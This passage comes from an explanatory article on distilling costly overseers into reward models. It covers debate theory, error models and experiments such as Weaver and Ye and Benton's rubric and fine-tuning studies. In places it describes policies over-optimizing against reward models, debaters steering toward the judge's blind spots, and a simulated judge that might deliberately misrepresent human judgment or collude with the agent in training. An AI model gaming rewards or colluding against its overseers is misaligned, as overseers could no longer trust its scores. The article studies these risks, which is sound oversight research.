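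In the prime-counting example, a reward model might partially succeed by learning a standard approximation, the limit divided by its natural logarithm, which gives about 148 primes below 1,024. It would correctly reject an answer of 500 but couldn't tell 172 from 173. It might agree with the judge on nearly all of an untrained policy's guesses, but over-optimization would then push the policy toward plausible counts, which the reward model can't judge.

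### Debate as a learning problem

Most theory of debate assumes debaters who already know how the judge will decide. Lechner and colleagues ask how many mistakes debaters make while they are still finding out. They treat debate as online learning, a standard setting in which a learner meets questions one at a time and tries to make few mistakes in total. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
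2. One debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, take turns giving arguments.
4. The judge, whom the paper models as a function called the verifier, returns a verdict of yes or no.

The debaters know the verifier class, which is the set of verifiers they could face, but not which verifier they are facing. For every question, each verifier in the class has exactly one answer that a Proposer can defend against any reply, and this counts as the true answer. A verdict after a badly argued debate can therefore be misleading even if the verifier works as intended. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's prediction differs from the true answer, which the debaters never see.

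The two debaters in a debate normally compete, and Lechner and colleagues show that this can hinder learning. Their example has one special question and infinitely many ordinary ones. The true answer to every ordinary question is no. On the special question, the verifier always gives the true answer, whatever the debaters argue. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer no to every ordinary question and learn the special answer the first time that question comes up.

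For opposed debaters, each ordinary question also has a hidden winning argument, which the Proposer must guess if the Responder fights back. In the worst case, the Proposer loses half the rounds whatever it does. The paper assumes that each debater minimizes its worst-case regret, where regret is the number of rounds it lost but could have won. A Proposer that always answers the special question at random meets this standard, because no other strategy has a better worst case. If the environment poses the special question in all T rounds, the pair makes T/2 mistakes on average.

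The example shows that minimizing worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but it leaves open whether opposed debaters trained in the usual way would fail. A Proposer that remembered the special answer would also minimize worst-case regret while making only one mistake, and ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it for remembering.

### When some verdicts are wrong

The result most relevant to distillation concerns a judge who sometimes errs. Let d be the number of mistakes that even the best cooperating debaters can't be sure of avoiding when every verdict is accurate. (This d is for a deterministic strategy, one that makes no random choices.) Now suppose that k verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a verifier class in which any debaters can expect a number of mistakes on the order of d times k:

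$$\text{debate: } \Omega(dk) \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary online learning: } k + O\big(\sqrt{kL} + L\big)$$

Ω means "at least a constant times" and O means "at most a constant times". L measures the difficulty of ordinary online learning, where the learner predicts a label for each question and then receives one. Each wrong label causes about one mistake in the long run in that setting, but can cause about d mistakes in debate.

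The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and no argument will persuade the judge, or the answer is yes and exactly one will. With an accurate judge, the debaters try two new arguments per round and know the answer after 2d rounds. If they alternate between predicting yes and no until then, they make d mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejects the persuasive argument the first k times, the debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it more than k times, and they have to keep guessing the answer in the meantime.

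For d = 10 and k = 100, the proof gives an average of about 1,000 mistakes in 4,000 rounds. The judge is wrong in at most 2.5 percent of rounds and the debaters in about 25 percent. If L is also 10 and the hidden constants are 1, the limit for ordinary online learning is about 142 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that keeps the expected number below 16dk for any verifier class, so mistakes under that strategy can't grow much faster than this.

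These theorems are about debaters, and they involve a reward model only if it replaces the judge. When a developer trains debaters on a distilled judge's decisions, each wrong verdict adds to k, so a judge with a steady error rate keeps increasing k for as long as training continues. The distilled judge's own training, however, supplies a verdict for every example it has to predict, much as in ordinary supervised learning, so the dk bound gives no reason to think that training the judge is especially fragile.

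The assumptions limit the result further. Verdicts are yes or no, the debaters choose from a finite list of arguments and know the verifier class, and an adversary picks which verdicts to corrupt after seeing the arguments. No adversary picks a reward model's errors, although a policy that searches for overrated answers can have a similar effect. The harm depends heavily on where the errors fall. In another of the paper's examples, they fall in a random third of the rounds, and the debaters make at least 1.5 mistakes for each wrong verdict.

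### Random errors and systematic ones

The same distinction matters when a reward model learns from the overseer. Write the overseer's score for an answer y as the sum of its true quality q, a bias b that affects every answer of that kind, and random noise n that averages zero:

$$v(y) = q(y) + b(y) + n$$

A reward model that minimizes its squared error learns the average score for each kind of answer. With enough examples the noise cancels, and what remains is:

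$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y)$$

If an overseer gets 20 percent of verdicts wrong at random, the reward model learns that correct answers pass 80 percent of the time and incorrect ones 20 percent. If it can distinguish the two kinds, it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, making it more reliable than the individual verdicts it learned from. But if the overseer's only error is to pass every incorrect answer written in a confident tone, the reward model learns to pass those answers too, and more verdicts only reinforce the error. Irving and colleagues note in passing the general rule that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

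Averaging can also take a lot of data. In the example of the 99 papers, a true claim always survives a random check and a false one survives about three times in four, so a few dozen debates would be enough to tell them apart. After five levels, a false claim may survive 99.9 percent of the time. The noise is still random, but a reward model would need thousands of verdicts on similar claims to detect the falsehood.

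In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument that a developer might make for deploying an AI research agent trained by debate. In their plan, a model simulates the human judge. They expect random errors to average out during training, so the developer has to bound the human's systematic error about the facts and the simulation's systematic error about the human. These errors can add up. If the human is wrong on 2 percent of debates and the simulation departs from the human on another 3 percent, the simulation may be wrong on 5 percent. A developer who measures only how often the reward model agrees with the overseer will miss the overseer's own errors.

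Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the human's error with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known, though the results may not hold elsewhere. Their main worry about the simulation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the whole argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human judges' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

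An error rate also depends on which questions the developer samples. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that even if a judge is wrong on only a small share of the questions people normally ask, trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to those questions. Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a toy experiment with a frozen judge that classified handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. The judge's errors were fairly scattered when the pixels were random, but when a dishonest debater chose some of the pixels, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same effect in AI-written research, where optimization pressure would leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

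Buhl and colleagues propose to continue debate and retraining throughout deployment, in settings where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Fresh verdicts can correct a reward model that has drifted away from the overseer, but they also contain the overseer's biases. The post on systematic errors proposes changing the debate so that Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up despite any errors in up to that fraction of answers. A commenter asked how anyone could verify a value for ε when many questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little.

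## Experiments on predicting costly verdicts

In the most direct experiments on distillation, researchers train a reward model on some of the overseer's verdicts and test how well it predicts the rest. They don't train a policy against the model, so these experiments measure its accuracy only on outputs that nobody has optimized to score well.

### Slow judgments in 2018

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict what people would conclude after several minutes of thought (*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018). Ought's page on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the problem as similar to the distillation step in the early rounds of iterated amplification, when helpers add little to the overseer's judgment.

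The researchers designed two tasks. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web. Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds on Fermi or 30 on Politifact, and could revise it twice as they got more time. They gave their final, slow judgment within about four minutes on Fermi and eight on Politifact. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments, a third of them slow.

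The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held back. In some runs the researchers also hid 97 percent of the slow judgments in the training data, to imitate a developer who buys many cheap judgments and few expensive ones. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, 3% of them | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% of them |
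|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on other people's judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matrix factorization, as in film recommendation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network version of the same idea | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
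| Predict people's average judgment given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Always guessing 50 percent gave an error of 0.137, which means that the slow judgments were typically 37 percentage points away from 50. The best method reduced the typical miss to 35 points on Politifact and 31 on Fermi. It relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It would be useless on a question that nobody had answered yet, which is always the situation when a reward model scores fresh rollouts.

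The researchers gave the models in the last two rows the correct answers. Predicting the truth with full confidence was worse than always guessing 50 percent, because people were often unsure or wrong. Predicting the average judgment for true statements and the average for false ones worked much better, and on Politifact it beat every method that lacked the answers. A model that knew more about the world could therefore have made better predictions, but only if it also learned how people's judgments differ from the truth.

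With 97 percent of the slow judgments hidden, the best methods still achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that they achieved with the full set. This would be encouraging if the dataset had been sound, but Evans and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for three reasons:

- Fast and slow judgments were too similar. Extra time made people more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so a cheap judgment was already a fair substitute for an expensive one.
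- Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The median participant answered only five questions per task, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled.
- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. The researchers tried several language models but found it difficult to train them on so little data without overfitting.

Evans and colleagues suggested using tasks that reward longer research and collecting datasets with millions of questions, made up mostly of fast judgments. They also suggested recording the steps people take as they deliberate, which would give a model data closer to the transcripts that H′ learns from in iterated amplification.

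### Thirty-three verifiers and one small scorer

By the mid-2020s, developers could download models that judged answers fairly well. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 of them into a system called Weaver. Each verifier has between 7 and 72 billion parameters and is either a reward model or a general language model prompted to judge answers. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each test question, and Weaver had to pick a correct one. This overseer takes a lot of computing, since all 33 models have to run on every answer.

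Averaging the scores works poorly because some verifiers are far more accurate than others. Learning how much weight to give each one normally takes many correct labels. Weaver needs labels for only 1 percent of the data, because it infers each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often that verifier agrees with the others. Before doing this, it converts every score to a yes or no and drops verifiers that give either verdict too often for the difficulty of the dataset.

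A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that verifier i is right with probability aᵢ on correct and incorrect answers alike. If two verifiers make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74 percent of answers, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90 percent for A, 80 for B and 60 for C. Suppose A then accepts an answer that B and C reject. A's verdict alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is correct, and the rejections by B and C divide those odds by 4 and by 1.5. This leaves 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance that the answer is correct, although a majority vote would reject it. Weaver solves a more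 general version of this problem, with separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers.

The method assumes that verifiers' errors are independent. If several verifiers overrate confident prose, they will agree more often, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy. *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, found that adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because their biases on hard questions were correlated. Agreement was still informative. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, individual verifiers were right 43 to 62 percent of the time, but when at least 20 of them agreed, their joint verdict was right 91 percent of the time.

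To reduce the compute Weaver needs, the researchers trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's estimated probability that an answer is correct. The model takes only the question and the answer as input and generates no reasoning.

### What the 98 percent refers to

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the scorer's success as 98.7 percent in some places and 98.2 percent in others. They sometimes call it a share of Weaver's accuracy and sometimes a share of its accuracy gain, but their results for each dataset show that it can only be a share of accuracy. In the table below, accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the system picks a correct answer, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

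| Dataset | First answer | Weaver | Distilled scorer | Share of accuracy kept | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.0 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 97.9% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 98.1% | 95% |
| MMLU College (academic subjects) | 82.6 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 98.1% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro (harder academic questions) | 69.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 97.3% | 88% |
| Average | 68.4 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 97.8% | 90% |

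The last column is calculated like the performance gap recovered, with the first answer as the baseline. It is a better measure than the share of accuracy kept, because even a useless scorer keeps a large share. A scorer trained on only 5 percent of the data averaged 68.4 percent accuracy, the same as taking the first answer. It kept 78 percent of Weaver's accuracy but almost none of the gain. Training on 20 percent of the data recovered about 35 percent of the gain, and training on half recovered about 67 percent. The figures in the table come from training on 80 percent.

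Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that the scorer uses 0.03 percent as much computing as Weaver, but that figure probably covers only the checking of answers. The totals they give are 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for Weaver and 1.01 for the scorer, or about 3 percent as much. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.) The smaller total probably includes the computing used to write the 100 answers, which the scorer does not reduce. Elsewhere they put the saving in combined computing at 97.3 percent.

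The scorer may also have seen some of the test questions during training. The researchers say they split the distillation data 80:20. If answers to the same question fell on both sides, the scorer could have learned which answers were right without learning how to check them. The researchers kept all answers to a question together to prevent this in a separate experiment on judges' prompts, but they don't mention doing so for the distillation. GPQA Diamond has fewer than 200 questions, so a rise from 42.6 percent with the smallest training set to 71.8 percent with the largest is surprisingly steep for such a small model.

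### Why sampled answers are an easy test

Even a clean split would test the scorer only on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which never changed during the experiment. If one answer in 10,000 had a feature that made the scorer badly overrate it, a test on 10,000 answers would include about one such answer, and the scorer's measured accuracy would barely change. Choosing the best of 100 answers is only a slightly harder test, since a set of 100 has about a 1 percent chance of containing such an answer.

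During reinforcement learning, over-optimization can make such overrated answers common. If every update raises their odds by 10 percent, 100 updates multiply those odds by nearly 14,000. The policy would then write such answers 58 percent of the time, even though the scorer's accuracy on the original test set would not have changed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model on held-out comparisons, on calibration and on the results of using it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it rates as 80 percent likely to be correct are correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested using Weaver's scores to select answers, but left training a policy on those scores to future work.

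### Copying a judge's verdicts on instructions

Other recent work distills a single large language model judge. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had models write instructions for everyday goals, such as selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The judge, GPT-5, looked for critical failures, flaws serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. One set of instructions for the apartment sale left out a required 30-day wait for the other owners to respond.

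The student was Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. Both models could compare the instructions with a reference version from the web, so the student had an easier job than a reward model that must judge an answer without one.

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the student on 200 examples that three people had also labeled. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 166 examples (83.0 percent) and the student on 161 (80.5 percent). The two models agreed with each other on 181 (90.5 percent) and disagreed on 19. Since every verdict was yes or no, exactly one model matched the human majority in each disagreement, so GPT-5 must have done so 12 times and the student 7 times.

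The student improved on its teacher in more than a third of the cases where they disagreed, at least by the human majority's standard. A split of 12 to 7 could easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't establish that the student was worse than GPT-5, though a larger test might.

The human standard was hard to produce. In early trials, many people flagged every difference from the reference, or missed obvious failures in well-written instructions. Their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training and a qualification test raised it to 0.59. When people also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, agreement fell to 0.31, so Chang and colleagues asked only whether an example contained any failure. Reviewers who agree on a verdict may therefore disagree about the reason for it.

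This experiment is far from distilling a human expert because its verdicts cost so little. GPT-5's verdicts cost about 15 dollars for 7,000, or 0.2 cents each, while the human labels cost about 6 dollars each. At those rates, the 73,000 training verdicts cost about 160 dollars, compared with about 440,000 dollars for human labels. In a training run of 100,000 rollouts, 73,000 verdicts would be a label ratio of 0.73. The experiment shows that a small model can copy a judge closely when verdicts are almost free, but it does not show how closely the model could do so with only a few thousand expert verdicts.

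### Cheaper labels and faster scores

Cheaper labels can provide some of the savings. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces GPT-4's verdicts with those of 80 short programs, which a language model writes once and which then run at almost no cost. The researchers trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 answer pairs, one with GPT-4's labels and one with the programs' labels. The programs' labels cost about one-fiftieth as much, and the version trained on them reached 92.2 percent accuracy on one of the two source datasets, competitive with the GPT-4 version.

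On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, models trained on the programs' labels scored about 4 points higher than models trained on GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 is the more capable judge. This may be because programs apply their rules consistently, which gives the reward model a simpler pattern to learn. The result should not carry over to verdicts that depend on understanding an argument, since no short program could produce them.

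Distillation can also remove the time a judge spends writing. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a teacher that writes out its reasoning before scoring a computer-generated image, and trains a student to give similar scores without the written reasoning. It also averages over the probabilities of the possible scores, which preserves detail that a single whole-number score loses. A judge that assigns 80 percent probability to a 4 and 20 percent to a 3 would output "4", and so would one that assigns 80 percent to a 4 and 20 percent to a 5. Their averages are 3.8 and 4.2. In reinforcement learning, that difference can determine which of two similar images the policy becomes more likely to produce.

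*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gives an idea of the prices involved. It used Claude Sonnet 5, a large commercial model, to find the first mistake in records of multi-step tasks, and compared it with a specialized model that scores every step.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Specialized scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 records (dollars) | 10.70 to 27.20 | 0.06 to 0.73 |
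| Typical wait per record (seconds) | 7.3 to 10.3 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The comparison covers only cost and speed because the specialized model was not a distilled copy of Claude. For 100,000 rollouts of similar length, the judge would cost between about 1,100 and 2,700 dollars, and the specialized model less than 75. Expert review would cost far more than either. A developer whose overseer is already a language model may care more about the time saved than the money.

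### Scalar and generative models on the same data

A generative reward model uses more compute per score than a scalar model because it writes out its reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a developer could use the same compute to generate more candidate answers instead. The extra compute is worthwhile only if the reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate.

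Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared the two designs using the same 3-billion-parameter base model and preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred answer on two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary but cite two earlier studies with the same result.

*PaTaRM* (2025) reports a similar gap. Its scalar models, trained on a small curated dataset, did poorly on public tests, and its researchers concluded that scalar models need much more data. If so, generative models should have the greatest advantage where expert verdicts are scarce. The researchers also noticed that a well-known scalar model did well on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench, which suggests that it had overfit to the kind of examples in RewardBench.

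The comparison by Wang and colleagues can't isolate the benefit of writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, because the two models also differed in other ways. The data included people's written reasons for each preference, and the generative model could learn from those reasons, while the scalar model was trained only on which answer won. Part of the generative model's advantage may therefore come from those reasons, which a bare preference does not convey, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also argues. The generative model was also given both answers side by side, whereas the scalar model scored each one alone.

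Developers who collect expert verdicts can also collect the main reason for each one. An expert who has spent an hour on a review can write down that reason in another minute, and a generative reward model can train on it.

A developer also doesn't have to generate written reasoning for every answer. *CAMEL* (2026) makes it depend on the model's confidence, with quick verdicts for easy cases and more reasoning for doubtful ones. In 2018, Ought had similarly wanted predictors that could detect unfamiliar cases and refer them to a person. Both ideas depend on good calibration, and the generative model in Wang and colleagues' study was often poorly calibrated. After it wrote out its reasoning, its stated probabilities often collapsed, so they were poor measures of how much better one answer was than another. When the researchers used those probabilities as rewards for training a policy, most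 of the generative model's advantage disappeared.

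## Experiments on training a policy against a distilled overseer

To test whether a reward model remains reliable once a policy trains on its scores, researchers have to distill the overseer, train a policy on the resulting reward model, and have the original overseer score what the policy writes. Ye and Benton did this with a reward model that started as a copy of the untrained policy, so it was no more capable than the model it graded. It learned from an expert's written reviews and scores.

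### Two tasks and two model experts

In the first task, Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much more capable commercial model, acts as the expert. It writes a critique, deliberates about the score, and then gives a score out of 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the plans on a scale where 50 is the work of a median alignment researcher. Training uses 500 story topics and about 300 research proposals, and testing uses separate sets.

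In each task, the ceiling is the policy trained directly on about 100,000 expert scores. The floor is the policy trained on the untrained grader's scores, and it recovered 8 percent of the gap on stories and 39 percent on plans. These floors are slightly high because the expert rescored the policy every 50 to 100 updates, and Ye and Benton kept the last version before its scores began to fall. A developer with no expert scores would not know when to stop.

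Ye and Benton also tried using the reviews to improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of reviews, this recovered none of the gap on stories and 25 percent of it on plans.

### Putting the reviews in the prompt

The cheapest way to teach a reward model that is itself a language model is to change its grading prompt. Ye and Benton's main version used rubrics, which are detailed grading instructions, and repeated this cycle:

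1. The current policy writes fresh outputs, and the expert reviews a sample.
2. The expert model compares its own reviews with the reward model's and writes a rubric. Each rubric draws on ten examples.
3. The researchers generate 20 rubrics for stories, or 10 for plans, and keep the three whose scores agree best with the expert's on several hundred reviewed outputs.
4. The policy trains for 50 updates on the combined scores from those three rubrics.
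5. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If its average score has not clearly fallen, the policy trains for another 50 updates. Otherwise the cycle starts again with new rubrics.

On stories, rubrics recovered up to 35 percent of the gap with about 3,000 expert reviews, a fiftieth of the number the ceiling required. Results barely improved after the first new set of rubrics. On plans, rubrics also recovered about 35 percent of the gap, with a thirtieth of the ceiling's reviews, but the untrained grader recovered 39 percent, so the rubrics added nothing. Most of the reviews were used to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimization.

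Complete reviews worked no better than rubrics as examples in the prompt. With five reviews in the prompt, the reward model could agree closely with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35 percent of the gap with 5,000 reviews, but the same method did not help with plans. In one such run, the stories eventually grew extremely long and switched between languages, and the expert's scores dropped sharply.

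The choice of outputs for the expert to review also made no difference. Ye and Benton compared random selection with selecting the outputs on which the reward model's own repeated grades varied most, and with selecting those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did. They explain the plateau by arguing that a grader's judgment becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it. After 350 updates, new prompts generally could not restore agreement to its starting level.

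Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that giving rubrics to a fine-tuned reward model did not stop policies from over-optimizing against it. Their overseer, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained reward models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, then trained three small policies against them. In one test, the overseer also wrote a rubric for each instruction. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the overseer and 0 is chance, the rubrics raised a 14-billion-parameter reward model from 42 to 61 without fine-tuning and from 88 to 90 with it.

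### Fine-tuning on full reviews

Fine-tuning changes the reward model's weights, so the model can learn from thousands of reviews, whereas a prompt holds ten. Ye and Benton trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's whole review, including the critique and the score. At fixed intervals they collected new reviews of the current policy's outputs, fine-tuned the reward model again, and continued training the same policy. The label ratios below count the reviews collected for each refit. They follow from the number of rollouts per update, which is 64 for stories and 128 for plans.

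| Version | First batch of reviews | Reviews per refit | Updates between refits | Label ratio | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.14 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.05 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 0.05 | 100% |

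The ultra-light version used a third as many reviews as the light version but did as well on stories. Its reward model trained on each review nine times instead of three, so both reward models trained on the same total number of examples. Ye and Benton attribute the missing 20 percent mainly to unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might have prevented.

At the ultra-light rate, a run of about 100,000 rollouts needs some 6,000 reviews, twice the number assumed in the earlier cost example. At one hour each, these reviews would cost $600,000. Reviewing every rollout would cost about 17 times as much.

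The first batch can't be much smaller. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of reviews made it agree with the expert less than it had before training, and agreement improved only with more reviews and several passes over them. Ye and Benton estimate that the first batch needs thousands to tens of thousands of reviews, so a developer who can afford only a few hundred may do better with a rubric.

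### Full reviews against bare scores

To see whether the written part of the reviews mattered, Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the scores alone. They used the same Qwen model with an output layer that predicts a number, and trained it on as many outputs as the heavy version. The policy over-optimized against this reward model within 200 updates. Each refit restored the reward model's agreement with the expert only temporarily, and the policy over-optimized against it again.

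This comparison changes two things at once, because the scalar model neither learned from the critiques nor wrote any reasoning before scoring. Liu and colleagues tested the two separately. Their score-only reward models led to over-optimization at every size, though larger ones delayed it. Reward models that reasoned before scoring failed in the same way when they were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only closeness to the overseer's score. Policies earned high scores from the overseer only when their reward models had first learned to reproduce the overseer's reasoning, and longer reasoning worked better than short.

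Ye and Benton also tried using written feedback without scores. They showed the reward model an output together with the expert's comments, and had it write its own assessment and score. They threw out assessments that mentioned the comments, then fine-tuned the reward model to produce the remaining ones from the output alone. This recovered about 80 percent of the gap on stories, the same as training on complete reviews at that budget. Human experts might prefer to work this way, since writing what is wrong with a plan is easier than deciding whether it deserves a 61 or a 64.

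The text may help partly because a bare verdict also rewards bad reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but justifies its choice by the reply's use of bullet points. The paper compares two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three public tests. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when it trained with one of them, but when it trained with the other, its reward rose while its performance collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had given an unsound reason for 37 to 62 percent of its correct verdicts, depending on the test, compared with 20 to 40 percent for the better one.

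Comparing two models that differ in size and training can't establish that the reasons caused the collapse. Another experiment by Lai and colleagues is more informative because it starts from one model. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for correct verdicts, the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40 to 47 percent on one test. When they also required its reasons to match a reference, the share fell to 29 percent, with nearly the same accuracy. They report that policies did better across several fields when their reward models had been trained to match reference reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched them, so these percentages depend on Gemini's judgment of which reasons are unsound.

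In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used critiques written by people. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training comparisons came with a critique, and the rest had just a preference. They trained a helper model on the critiques to list the points that a good review of two given answers should cover. During training, a reward model received a reward for a correct verdict and an extra reward for covering those points accurately. If a list has five points and the review gets three right, misses one and misstates one, its coverage score is 0.67 out of 1. The helper could also write lists for the other 48,000 comparisons, so the critiques guided training on those too. The resulting reward models beat ones trained without critiques on seven public tests. Those tests measure prediction, though, and the two models that Lai and colleagues compared show that equally accurate reward models can give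 very different results when used for training.

### Advantage correlation

Since a full training run is expensive, Ye and Benton looked for a way to tell in advance whether a reward model would be useful. Let J be the expert's average score for the policy's outputs, R_E the expert's score for one output, and A_E and A_R that output's advantages under the expert and the reward model. Their argument takes three lines:

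$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\, R_E(x,y)$$

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\, A_R(x,y)$$

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A_E(x,y)\, A_R(x,y)\big]$$

The first line is exact because the expert's average changes only through some outputs becoming more likely and others less. The second assumes that training changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the reward model, scaled by the update size η. Substituting the second into the first gives the third. The expert's advantage can replace its score there because A_R averages zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's mean changes nothing. Dividing by the spread of both sets of advantages for each prompt, then averaging over prompts, gives the advantage correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

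Suppose the policy writes four stories on one topic:

| Story | Expert's score | Reward model's score | Expert's advantage | Reward model's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | +15 | +15 | 225 |
| B | 60 | 60 | +5 | −5 | −25 |
| C | 50 | 70 | −5 | +5 | −25 |
| D | 40 | 50 | −15 | −15 | 225 |

The products average 100 and both sets of advantages have a variance of 125, so the correlation is 100/125, or 0.8. The reward model scores every story at least as high as the expert does, and ten points higher on average, but this doesn't affect the result because a policy learns only from differences between outputs for the same prompt.

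Among reward models made in the same way, Ye and Benton found that a higher correlation usually meant a better policy. But in later rounds with rubrics, the expert's scores sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. An estimate based on the same first-order reasoning predicted improvement far too often, including when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that improvement is gradual, while failures such as incoherence or runaway length happen suddenly.

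Another weakness of the formula is that it counts every prompt equally. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on a topic where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and −0.2 on a topic where they have a standard deviation of 20. The average correlation is 0.3. But if the reward model's advantages are equally spread on both topics, the expected change in the expert's score is negative, because the expected loss on the second topic is larger than the expected gain on the first.

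The correlation also holds only for the outputs the policy writes now. Suppose the example included a fifth kind of story, which the expert scores at 10 and the reward model at 100. If one story in 1,000 were of this kind, the correlation would still be 0.78. It would fall to zero if these stories made up about 6 percent of the policy's output, and to −0.49 at 20 percent. A developer therefore has to keep measuring the correlation on fresh outputs. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 expert scores for each clean measurement, which would take half a working year for an expert who spends an hour on each output.

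Liu and colleagues' results show that a one-time measurement of agreement with the overseer can rank reward models badly. Their 14-billion-parameter grader with rubrics scored 90 on their agreement scale, but policies trained against it over-optimized. A 4-billion-parameter model that had learned the overseer's reasoning scored only 86, yet policies trained against it earned high scores from the overseer.

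### Fresh reviews during training

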